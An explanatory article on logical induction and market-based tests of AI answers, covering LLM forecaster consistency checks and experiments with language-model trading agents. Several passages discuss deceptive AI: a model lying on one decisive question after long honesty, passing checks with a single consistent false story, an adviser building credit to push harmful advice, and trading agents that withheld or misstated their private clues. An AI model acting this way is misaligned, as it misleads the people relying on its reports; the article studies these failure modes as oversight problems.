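Each day, the algorithm computes the merged trader's strategy and then posts prices that are safe against it. *Market Logic I*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that traders in markets of this kind don't need to be rational in any sense. Nearly all the programs on the list are useless, and the budgets limit the damage they can do. Each program also follows its rule regardless of who is on the other side of the bet, so the market avoids the problem that Milgrom and Stokey identified, in which informed traders refuse to bet.

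### Why no trader can exploit these prices

Suppose that some efficient trader did exploit the prices. It is on the list at some position $k$, and its losses are limited, so there is a budget $b$ under which it trades without interference. Its gains have no upper limit. The merged trader includes this trader with weight $2^{-k-b}$, and everything else in the mixture can lose at most $2. In any plausible world, therefore,

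$$\text{merged trader's value} \;\ge\; 2^{-k-b} \times \text{exploiter's value} - 2.$$

If the exploiter's value can grow without limit, so can the merged trader's. But the pricing step keeps the merged trader's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

The argument also limits what any one trader can win, since its value must stay below $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For trader 3 with a budget of $4, the limit is $384. For trader 50 with the same budget, it is about 54 quadrillion dollars. The criterion requires only that the limit be finite, but the guarantee becomes very weak for traders far down the list.

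The design resembles the market of Kelly bettors that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed, in which money moves to whoever has forecast well, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as an extension of it. But traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' market don't need to forecast anything. If φ and "not φ" each sell for 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of $1, without knowing what φ means. Each trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge, and the prices have to be consistent with all of these pieces.

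### One trader, worked by hand

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Let claim $n$ be "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each claim is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program on that input. But the program is slow, so the proof of claim $n$ appears only on day $10n$.

Suppose a trader buys one share of claim $n$ on day $n$ if the price is below 90 cents and every claim it already holds a share in has been proved. Suppose also that the market prices each new claim at 80 cents.

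| Day | The trader buys | Profit from shares already proved | Value if the new claim is false | Value if the new claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claim 1 | 0 | −$0.80 | $0.20 |
| 10 | claim 10 | $0.20 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| 100 | claim 100 | $0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| 1,000 | claim 1,000 | $0.60 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| 10,000 | claim 10,000 | $0.80 | $0.00 | $1.00 |

The trader holds at most one unproven share at a time, so it can never be more than 90 cents down. Each purchase earns at least 10 cents once the proof appears. If the price of claim $n$ on day $n$ were below 90 cents infinitely often, the trader could always buy another share after each proof, and its profit would grow without limit. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so the price of claim $n$ on day $n$ can be below 90 cents only a finite number of times.

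The same argument works for any threshold below $1, not only 90 cents. If the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader that bought each time would earn at least 1 cent per purchase, and its profit would be unlimited. The price can therefore be below 99 cents only a finite number of times. Because this holds for every threshold below $1, the price of claim $n$ on day $n$ must approach $1 as $n$ grows, although the proof appears only on day $10n$. The result would be the same if the proof appeared on day $2^n$, because the trader would wait longer between purchases but would still make an unlimited number of them.

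The trader doesn't check whether the claims are provable, and it never examines the program. The list of traders includes one that buys this series and one for every other series a program can quickly write out, including series of false claims. Traders that buy false claims lose their budgets. The trader that buys this series keeps its money because its claims are true, so its orders continue to affect prices.

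The rule needs two changes before it formally counts as a trader. First, its orders must vary continuously with the price, but they jump from one share to none at 90 cents. A smoothed version buys a full share at 80 cents or less, nothing at 90 cents or more, and a proportionate amount in between, such as half a share at 85 cents. It buys very little just under 90 cents, but versions with higher thresholds cover those prices. Second, the trader must check which of the claims it holds shares in have been proved, which could take too long. On day $n$ it limits the time for this check and treats a claim as unproved if the check hasn't finished. This delays its purchases but doesn't stop them.

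The proof doesn't give a date by which the prices will be good. If the smoothed trader is number 10 on the list and has a budget of $1, the limit on its winnings is $6,144. It earns at least 10 cents per share, so it can buy fewer than 61,440 shares below 90 cents. But because the proofs arrive on day $10n$, each purchase comes ten times later than the one before, so this limit doesn't guarantee good prices within any realistic time. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose traders of this kind to keep the proof simple, and that a cleverer trader would profit faster from the same mistake.

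### Prices that settle and agree with one another

Garrabrant and colleagues collected properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. They designed the algorithm for only two of these: a computer can calculate the probabilities, and nobody can exploit them in practice. They then proved that ten others follow. The proofs mostly take the same form as the worked example. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, summarises the idea: if an efficient method can spot a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use it to exploit the market.

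The price of every sentence eventually settles. If it didn't, it would fall below one level, say 40 cents, and rise above a higher one, say 60 cents, infinitely often. A trader could buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60 cents, earning at least 20 cents each time, without predicting when the price would turn. But it would have to limit its holdings. A trader that bought ten shares, sold them, then bought a hundred, then a thousand, would profit every time, but the amount at risk would grow without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

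The settled prices also obey the rules of probability, a property known as coherence. Suppose that φ and ψ can't both be true, and that the prices have settled at 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". A trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for 70 cents and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents. Whatever happens, the share it bought pays exactly what it owes on the two it sold, so it keeps 10 cents. It can repeat this every day, so prices can't settle at these values. Similar traders force the price of every provable sentence to $1 and of every refutable one to zero.

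The price of a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted settles strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share once the price was below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it was below 25 cents, and so on. It would collect an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than $1, and there would always be a plausible world in which the sentence is true and every share pays out. No one would ever pay the trader, because the sentence never resolves. But the definition of exploitation counts possible gains, so a logical inductor can't let the price fall to zero.

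This limits how far the prices lead to the truth. If the Peano axioms are consistent, they can't prove that they are. A logical inductor that uses them as its deductive process will therefore never become certain of their consistency, even though most mathematicians think they are consistent. The same applies to the general claim that the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The market becomes nearly certain of each new case, but if no proof of the general claim exists, its price stays below $1 however many cases come out true. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method whose prices are coherent in the limit can become certain of every true generalisation.

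"Logical Induction" also proves a weaker result that may be more useful in practice. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "no proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms" approaches $1$ as $n$ grows. So the market eventually gives a probability close to $1$ that any particular search for a contradiction will fail.

### Recognising patterns before the proofs arrive

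Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve for provable and refutable sentences. A market could price every sentence at zero and raise a sentence's price to $1 when its proof appears. It would eventually price all of them correctly, but it would be useless as a guide to open questions. The worked example shows why a logical inductor does better. If an efficient program can write out a series of provable claims, then the price of claim $n$ on day $n$ approaches $1, no matter how long the proofs take. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. They compare it to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

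The prices also come to reflect relationships between claims before anyone knows which claims are true. Suppose three shares pay $1 if the slow program's output on input $n$ is 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Exactly one of them will pay. If each share were priced at 30 cents, a trader who knew nothing about which output was likely could buy all three for 90 cents and be sure of a 10-cent profit, so on day $n$ the three prices must add up to nearly $1 when $n$ is large.

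Some series of claims have no pattern that an efficient program can use. One example is a series of claims that certain digits of π are 7s, where the digits are too far along for anyone to calculate in time. About one in ten should be a 7. If the market priced these claims at 5 cents, a trader could buy them all and earn 5 cents per share on average. If it priced them at 15 cents, a trader could sell them and earn the same. If no efficient method can pick out the 7s, the price of the claims approaches 10 cents. Each price moves to 0 or $1 once the deductive process settles the claim.

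A logical inductor is also well calibrated in a limited sense. Among the claims in a series that the market prices at around 80 cents, the fraction that are true settles at around 80% as the series goes on, if it settles at all. The market also has no biases that traders can detect from the prices, such as overpricing claims whenever their prices are above 50 cents.

The qualification concerns groups of claims that are either all true or all false. Suppose the first claim depends on whether one distant digit of π is even, the next 10 all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third and the next 1,000 on a fourth. Since nobody can predict the digits, 50 cents is the right price for every claim. But if the group of 100 turns out to be true, at least 90% of the first 111 claims are true. If the group of 1,000 then turns out to be false, at most 10% of the first 1,111 are true. The market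 looks badly calibrated at both points, even though it couldn't have done better. In such a series, the fraction of true claims never settles, and the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning close to the price.

Faster feedback removes this difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero on any selection of claims for which an efficient program can determine how each claim turned out before the market prices the next.

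### Sentences about their own price

A market that prices every sentence must also price sentences about itself. Let sentence $n$ be "on day $n$, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". A high price would make the sentence false, and a low price would make it true, so traders in an ordinary prediction market would have no stable price to agree on.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents as $n$ grows. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and traders would sell it. Because their orders are continuous, buying and selling balance at a price so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below 80 cents. The price can then be read as the chance that it will be below. If the sentences were true less often than that, traders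 could profit by selling them, and if more often, by buying them.

A price of 80 cents is the best available to traders who have to act before they can calculate the price precisely enough to see whether it is below 80 cents. It isn't close to the truth about any single sentence, because anyone who does that calculation later can see whether the sentence is true.

The market also prices sentences about its own future prices. For a series of claims that a program can write out quickly, today's price comes to match the market's current expectation of the price on any later day, as long as that day can be calculated in advance. Hubinger hoped that training would give M's predictions the same property, but in a logical inductor it follows from the criterion.

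## Can logical induction be used to get true answers from an AI?

Logical induction describes how a reasoner should price claims it hasn't yet checked. Getting true answers from an AI system is a different problem, because the system may know the answer and report something else. The theory offers no direct solution, and its algorithm is far too slow to run. But one of its ideas is useful in practice. A trader can profit from contradictory prices without knowing which of them is wrong, and researchers have used this idea to test the answers of language models.

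### Beliefs and reports

The organiser of a prediction market pays traders to reveal what they know, but the traders in logical induction have no private knowledge. Each one is a program on a list that the algorithm generates, and all the market's information about which sentences are true comes from the published proofs. The programs also have no aims beyond following their rules. An AI system that people question, however, may both know things its users don't and have a reason to mislead them.

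In logical induction, the prices are the reasoner's own beliefs, and the theory assumes they can be read directly. A developer could instead treat an AI system's stated probabilities as prices and require that no efficient trader can exploit them. This would rule out some lies. For example, if the system kept assigning a probability of 0.2 to provable claims of a recognisable kind, a trader could buy them and profit without limit. But the criterion allows any finite number of bad prices, so a system could still satisfy it after answering honestly for years and then lying about the one question on which a major decision depends.

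The payoffs also limit the range of questions. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences don't have to be mathematical. If they described the bits of a webcam image, the market would learn to predict the video feed. But something would still have to publish the correct bits, as the deductive process publishes proofs.

### How long a user would have to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". One reason is running time. Before the algorithm accepts an order, it checks the trader's possible losses in every plausible world. If a trader's holdings involve 300 basic sentences and the proofs so far don't constrain any of them, the algorithm must check $2^{300}$ combinations of truth values, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

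A user also can't direct the algorithm to a particular question. Someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) has to wait while it works through its list of traders, most of which have nothing to do with prime numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program could allocate computing time, using a logical inductor to judge which facts are related, but they call this speculative.

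Even with unlimited computing power, a user wouldn't know when to trust a price. Suppose somebody had a program that took any sentence and any margin, and calculated a date after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such program exists, because it would make it possible to decide whether any sentence φ is provable. One would run two searches at once:

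1. The first search looks for a proof of φ.
2. The second search goes through later and later days and smaller and smaller margins, and stops if it finds a price outside the margin after the calculated date.

Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any margin, a day after which φ's price must stay within that margin of $1 if φ is provable. Another program could then run two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin and a later day on which the price is too low. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. For example, a price that settles at 97 cents will eventually break the rule for a margin of 1 cent. One search would always finish and show whether φ is provable, but logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every sentence in a theory like the Peano axioms. So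 a user who sees a price of 60 cents has no general way to calculate how long to wait before concluding that no proof is coming.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that the theory of logical induction sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded computing power can work out and gives no usable estimate of the computation a task requires. An overseer therefore can't use the theory to judge whether an AI system that claims not to know an answer could have found it.

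### Prices for sentences that no proof settles

If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, its price settles between \$0 and \$1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final price is at least $C \cdot 2^{-\kappa}$ and at most $1 - C \cdot 2^{-\kappa}$, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and $C$ is a fixed constant. For a sentence that takes 100 bits to describe, the lower limit is about $C \times 10^{-30}$, so these limits allow almost any price.

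There are many consistent ways to extend the axioms so that they settle every question, and the final prices spread a total weight of 1 over these extensions. If a sentence that the original axioms leave open has a final price of 70 cents, it is true in extensions that together carry 70% of the weight. The price doesn't mean that 70% of similar sentences turn out to be true, since none of them is ever proved or disproved. A user therefore learns very little from it about whether the sentence is really true.

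### One list of proofs or every list

Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor relative to one deductive process. A researcher who works on the theory argued in an online discussion that this was a mistake, and that the criterion should require a procedure to work for every deductive process. Otherwise, a designer could tailor the prices to one process using answers known in advance, and the procedure would not have to learn them. The stronger requirement suits elicitation better, because the point of asking an AI system is to get answers that nobody could have built in beforehand. The published algorithm already meets this requirement because it accepts any deductive process as input, so the dispute is about the definition.

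The argument came up in a discussion of markets whose prices never change, which can fail the original criterion even when their prices look sensible. Suppose the axioms place no constraints on a series of coin flips, and a market always prices "the first $k$ flips are all heads" at $2^{-k}$ dollars. A trader that buys one share of each claim never spends more than $1 in total, and all its shares pay if every flip is heads, which no proof rules out. It therefore exploits the market just as a trader does by repeatedly buying an unprovable sentence while its price falls towards zero.

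The researcher described a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. The two criteria differ for a single deductive process, but the researcher recalled an unpublished proof that any procedure satisfying the weaker one for every process also satisfies the original. The proof may need further technical assumptions, and the researcher hadn't written it up when a reader later asked for it.

### Where the market's logic comes from

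In a logical inductor, the prices of a sentence and its negation come to add up to $1. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in his posts on market logic that this results only from how the market values bets, so it isn't evidence that any rational reasoner must follow the classical rules of probability. The market credits traders with what their shares would be worth in each plausible world, where every sentence is either true or false.

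A trader who buys a sentence and its negation for less than $1 in total is sure to profit only if one of them is certain to pay out. If the sentence is too vague to be settled, the trader may never get anything back. *Market Logic II* makes this point about Dutch book arguments in general, which can show that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1 only by assuming that somebody will certainly settle the bet.

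Demski then sketches a market without that assumption. Its goods can have any price from 0 to $1 and never have to pay out. A bet against good G is worth $1 minus the price of G. A contract on "G or H" pays whichever of the two is worth more, so when G costs 70 cents, "G or not G" is worth 70 cents. Demski also defines a second kind of "or", which pays the sum of the two prices up to a maximum of $1, so "G or not G" is always worth $1. The two definitions agree when every price is either 0 or $1, which is the case classical logic describes.

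Demski wrote the posts quickly and hadn't checked all the details. He tentatively proposes the result as a logic for vague ideas, and admits that it may not persuade people who think every meaningful statement is true or false. The distinction between vague statements and true-or-false ones still affects how to read an AI system's answers. If a system gives 0.4 to "the treaty was fair" and 0.4 to "the treaty was unfair", it may be contradicting itself, or it may be leaving 0.2 for the possibility that neither description fits. A consistency test can find a contradiction only if the questions specify how to treat unclear cases.

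### Betting against a model's forecasts

A trader can also exploit contradictions between forecasts before the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models about future events and measured the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against their answers.

The test treats a model's probabilities as the opening prices of an LMSR market with $b = 1$. The trader may move each price once. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee, whatever happens, and it is zero if the answers are consistent. Suppose that a model gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a rewording of the same question. The trader does best by moving both prices to 0.555:

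| Trade | Profit if the answer is yes | Profit if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.555 | −0.2321 | 0.3943 |
| 0.4 to 0.555 | 0.3275 | −0.2989 |
| Total | 0.0954 | 0.0954 |

Because every score is a guaranteed profit, Paleka and colleagues can add up scores from different kinds of inconsistency. They count a model as failing a check if the trader's guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is about what the trader makes when a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. An error of the same size gives the trader a larger profit when a probability is near 0 or 1. If a model gives 0.89 to a claim and 0.01 to its negation, the sum is again off from 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057.

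Paleka and colleagues checked forecasts against ten logical rules. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P must equal the probability that both happen. They collected questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. Language models wrote the related questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups of related questions.

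The models were often inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites and 52% of those on news questions. All the models date from 2024, so these rates may not describe current ones.

The outcomes of the questions were already known, so Paleka and colleagues could compare inconsistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For comparison, the last row shows the correlation between the models' error rates on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and their Brier scores.

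| Measure | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Together, the ten checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The conditional checks did much better on both sets of questions, so their success is probably not just chance from picking the best of ten results. But the same small group of forecasters produced both sets of results.

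### Why consistent answers can still be false

Every probability distribution over the possible outcomes passes all ten checks, including one that favours outcomes that won't happen. Suppose a model gives a 100% probability that a company will go bankrupt, that its shares will become worthless and that its chief executive will resign. If its other answers fit this story, the trader can't win anything, even if the company is thriving. A dishonest model could therefore pass by choosing one false story and answering every question as though it were true. The checks do make lying harder, because the model has to keep its story consistent across questions that it answers separately.

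A forecaster can pass some of the checks even more easily by giving no information. One that answers 0.5 to everything passes the rewording check, the negation check and a third check on how forecasts should respond to evidence. It fails the conditional check, because its other answers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both events happen, but it answers 0.5. The trader can then guarantee a profit of 0.07.

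Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model related questions and replaces its original answer with the price the trader would move it to. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, this made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks.

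The worked example shows one reason why accuracy need not improve. The trader's guaranteed profit equals the guaranteed improvement in the total logarithmic score for the two questions, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer to the question the user asked. If the model gave that question 0.7 and the answer is yes, moving to 0.555 makes the forecast worse. The guarantee also holds only if the two questions mean exactly the same thing, which in these experiments depended on one language model's rewording and another model's check of it.

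Training a model to pass the checks could make it consistent without making it accurate. As a safeguard, Paleka and colleagues suggest an adversary that looks for questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself. Their tests used ten fixed rules, so this would bring the method closer to logical induction, whose traders search for every pattern an efficient program can find. They also released 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so that people can compare forecasters before the outcomes are known.

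### Deciding which adviser to trust

Consistency tests don't help a user choose between two advisers who are each consistent but disagree. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) adapts the idea of competing traders to decisions. Its agent faces a series of choices and sees only the reward of the option it takes. The agent consults a list of hypotheses, which can be thought of as advisers. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1.

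For each decision, advisers bid the reward they promise the agent, and none can bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent actually got. Suppose two advisers, Ann and Bob, have 2 dollars each. Ann promises 0.8, but her advice earns 0.5. Bob promises 0.6, and his advice earns 0.6. Ann wins the first five auctions and loses 0.3 each time, which leaves her with 0.5. She can no longer outbid Bob, who breaks even every time he wins.

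Every adviser also receives a small allowance. The total allowance per decision shrinks towards zero, but each adviser's allowances add up without limit over time. Ann can therefore eventually win again, so the agent keeps testing her. The agent may keep rejecting an adviser who promises more than the agent expects only if that adviser's losses in these tests grow without limit. The agent's expectations must also not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.

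Oesterheld and colleagues explain that an agent can't simply use a logical inductor to estimate the reward of each option and then choose the best, because it is difficult to say what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. This can work if the agent sometimes chooses at random, but they don't think rationality should require that.

The auction needs only a reward that the agent can observe, with no proofs and no judgement of whether an adviser's claims were true. This makes it better suited than logical induction to choosing between AI advisers. But the winner depends only on the immediate reward, so advice that brings a high reward now and does harm later can still win. An adviser that regularly delivers more than it promises also builds up wealth, which it could later spend to get bad advice accepted at an important moment. Like logical induction, the theory guarantees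 good behaviour only in the long run, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether it can help to build better systems in practice.

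## Do markets of language-model agents find the right price?

The traders in a logical inductor have no information beyond the published proofs. Language models trading in a market could each have facts that the others lack, and the market might combine those facts into one price. This works only if each agent can infer the others' information from their trades and the agents don't all make the same mistakes. Experiments published in 2026 tested both conditions.

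### Three agents with private clues

Galanis gave three agents clues that together always settled a question, and checked whether the price ended at the right answer. A contract paid £1 if a company's profits exceeded a target. The answer depended on three clues, such as whether sales in one country would pass a million. Each clue was "yes" or "no" with equal probability, independently of the others. The agents started with £1,000 each and took turns trading with an LMSR market maker for three, six or nine rounds. They all knew the rules and who had seen which clues.

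In the easiest version, each agent sees one of three clues, and the contract pays if at least two are "yes". Suppose all three are "yes". The other two clues have four possible combinations, and three of them make the contract pay, so the first agent should move the price to 0.75. If its clue had been "no", it would have moved the price to 0.25, so the second agent can tell from the price that the first clue is "yes". Since the second agent's own clue is also "yes", the contract is certain to pay, and the agent should move the price to 1.

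The hardest version copies the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which each person can see whether the others' faces are dirty but can't see her own. Each agent sees the other two agents' clues and not its own. The contract pays if exactly two clues are "yes". All three are "yes", so the right price is 0, and the agents can get there in three steps:

1. The first agent sees two "yes" clues, so the contract pays only if its own clue is "no". It sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two "no" clues, it would have known that the contract couldn't pay and set the price at 0. Everyone now knows that the second and third clues are not both "no".
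2. The second agent also sees two "yes" clues and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third clue had been "no", the second agent would have known from step 1 that its own clue was "yes". That would have made exactly two, and it would have moved the price to 1.
3. The third agent sees that the first two clues are "yes". Because the second agent didn't move the price to 1, the third agent's own clue must be "yes" as well. All three are "yes", and it moves the price to 0.

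The third agent has to learn from a price that didn't move.

A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky predicts that the price will reach the right answer in all the versions. It covers separable contracts, for which the traders can't all remain at the same expected value while the payoff is still uncertain. A contract that pays if two traders' coins match isn't separable, because each trader expects 0.5 whatever her own coin shows. Under the theorem, rational traders bring all their information into the price of a separable contract in every equilibrium, whatever the opening price and however far ahead they plan. The theorem assumes that trading never ends, but traders who think only about the current round need just one turn each.

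### How often the price was right

In January 2026, Galanis ran a first wave of 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models that run on a local computer. The table gives the price that should follow each agent's first trade and the median market's final probability for the correct outcome.

| Version | Contract pays if | Correct prices, agent by agent | Median probability on the correct outcome |
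|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two clues are "yes" | 0.75, 1, 1 | nearly 1 |
| Medium | all three are "yes" (the third is "no") | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | nearly 1 |
| Hard | all three are "yes" (and they are) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are "yes" (all three are) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The median leaves out the worst failures. In the very hard version, more than 19% of markets gave the correct outcome a probability below one in 400 million. Agents would have earned an average of £25 per market if every price had ended at the right value, but they lost an average of £46. The sponsor of an LMSR market expects to pay for information, but here the market maker gained about £138 per market, and many of the prices were still wrong.

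In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the strongest models. They did better in the three easier versions. Every one of their medium markets ended within 0.1 of the right price, compared with 69.3% in the first wave. In the hard version 51.4% did, compared with 43.8% for the four highest-rated teams of the first wave. The very hard version came out differently:

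| Final price, very hard version | All first-wave teams | Four highest-rated first-wave teams | April 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the right price | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 away from the right price | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anything else | 13.4% | 12.5% | 6.9% |

The stronger models were confidently wrong less often, but they didn't find the answer more often. The first two agents should set a price of 0.5, so a market that ends there is consistent with agents who understood their own clues but learned nothing from the others' trades. When Galanis asked the first-wave models about the dirty faces puzzle in a separate session, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

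### What made no difference

Galanis also varied the trading conditions. In half of the markets, the agents were told to maximise their profit in the current round only. In the other half, they were told to maximise it over all their rounds and to consider how their trades would affect the others. The agents could post public comments in half of the markets, and the number of rounds and the opening price also varied. None of this had a detectable average effect on accuracy. The opening price mattered only in the very hard version, where the least accurate markets did even worse when the price started closer to the truth.

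Ostrovsky's theorem also predicts that comments have no effect, but for a different reason. In theory, the price ends up right without them. But in the very hard markets, the price was usually wrong, and any two agents could have settled the question by truthfully posting what they saw. The lack of effect there is a failure of the agents and doesn't confirm the theorem.

Before trading in a further 1,728 markets, the agents read a summary of which factors had affected accuracy and profits in the first wave. This feedback didn't improve accuracy, but it was general advice and didn't include an agent's own record of gains and losses. Every market also started afresh with equal budgets, so money couldn't move over time from inaccurate agents to accurate ones, as it does among Kelly bettors.

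Each agent also wrote a private justification that it could read later. Galanis compared these notes with the public comments for signs that agents were hiding what they knew. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, but this is weak evidence, since a comment can be short without hiding anything. A more direct test used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each comment revealed the agent's clue, withheld it or stated the opposite. Withholding and lying became more common in the harder versions and after the agents received feedback that comments don't affect accuracy.

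The agents don't seem to have concealed their clues as part of a plan, because none of them adjusted its openness to the number of turns it had left. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and the agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when they knew that the market would last nine. The third agent always trades in those rounds, so the pattern could also come from its position. An agent loses nothing by revealing its clue on its last turn, which for the first agent in a six-round market is round 4, but the first and second agents were no more open on their last turns. These results cover only the January models.

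### Compared with markets of people

Markets of people lose much of the traders' private information too. Page and Siemroth could measure this loss because they knew exactly what each trader in their experimental markets had been told (*How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, 2021). Shachat and Srinivasan found much worse results in some laboratory markets, where prices had no correlation with what the assets were worth (*Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, 2022).

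These numbers aren't directly comparable with Galanis's, because Page and Siemroth estimated how much information entered the price, while Galanis counted how many markets ended near the right answer. Also, no group of people played the same games as the agents. Studies of reasoning that Galanis reviews offer a closer comparison. In one, 93% of people chose rationally, but only 44% could also reason from others' rationality to the third level, and 22% to the fourth. People playing the dirty faces game also did well in the simplest case and much worse as the chain of reasoning grew. The agents failed at about the same depth.

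### When every trader makes the same mistakes

Galanis's agents started with different clues, but in many proposed uses the traders would be copies of one model with the same information. Such a market could improve on a single copy only by cancelling out the copies' separate errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) measured how much of the error could cancel.

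Suppose that $N$ forecasters have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big(N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

The first term adds up the $N$ separate variances, and the second adds up what each forecaster shares with each of the others. The average of $n$ independent forecasters has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

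$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.37, independent forecasters, and forty copies are equivalent to about 1.41. As the number of copies $N$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so no number of copies is equivalent to more than about 1.43 independent forecasters.

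The experiment used questions from TruthfulQA, each reduced to one right and one wrong answer. Ten agents traded in random order for three rounds on each question. Each agent began with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions. An agent named an answer and its confidence, and bet only if its confidence was above the market price. It then spent a share of its wealth equal to its confidence minus the price. For example, at a price of 0.5, an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 would spend $45, which would move the price to 0.68.

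A single agent answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies scored 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6%. Begin and colleagues conclude that the market fails to match a single agent, but their margins of error are too wide to show that. They also give three different figures for ten honest copies, 67.6%, 68.0% and 70.4%, and use the first for a market with one hostile trader as well. It is safer to conclude that adding copies didn't help.

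Copies of one model have the same knowledge and differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. The correlation between copies rose to 0.85 with less randomness and fell to 0.21 with much more, but the added randomness also reduced accuracy to 62%. Averaging many copies can therefore reduce only the errors caused by this randomness, not mistakes that come from the training data.

### How training affects the correlation

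Developers usually train a language model first on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers. Many then apply preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to give answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after direct preference optimization, a form of this last stage that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Stage | Error correlation | Accuracy | Ten copies are worth |
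|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | Example answers | 0.56 | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| | Plus preferences | 0.80 | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | Example answers | 0.47 | 67.9% | 1.9 |
| | Plus preferences | 0.75 | 78.1% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Example answers | 0.18 | 54.3% | 3.8 |
| | Plus preferences | 0.64 | 58.8% | 1.5 |

The correlation rose in all three comparisons. The Llama pair started from identical weights, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of the preference stage. But the earlier Llama model was barely better than guessing, and nearly random errors are bound to look independent. Begin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the two Tulu pairs.

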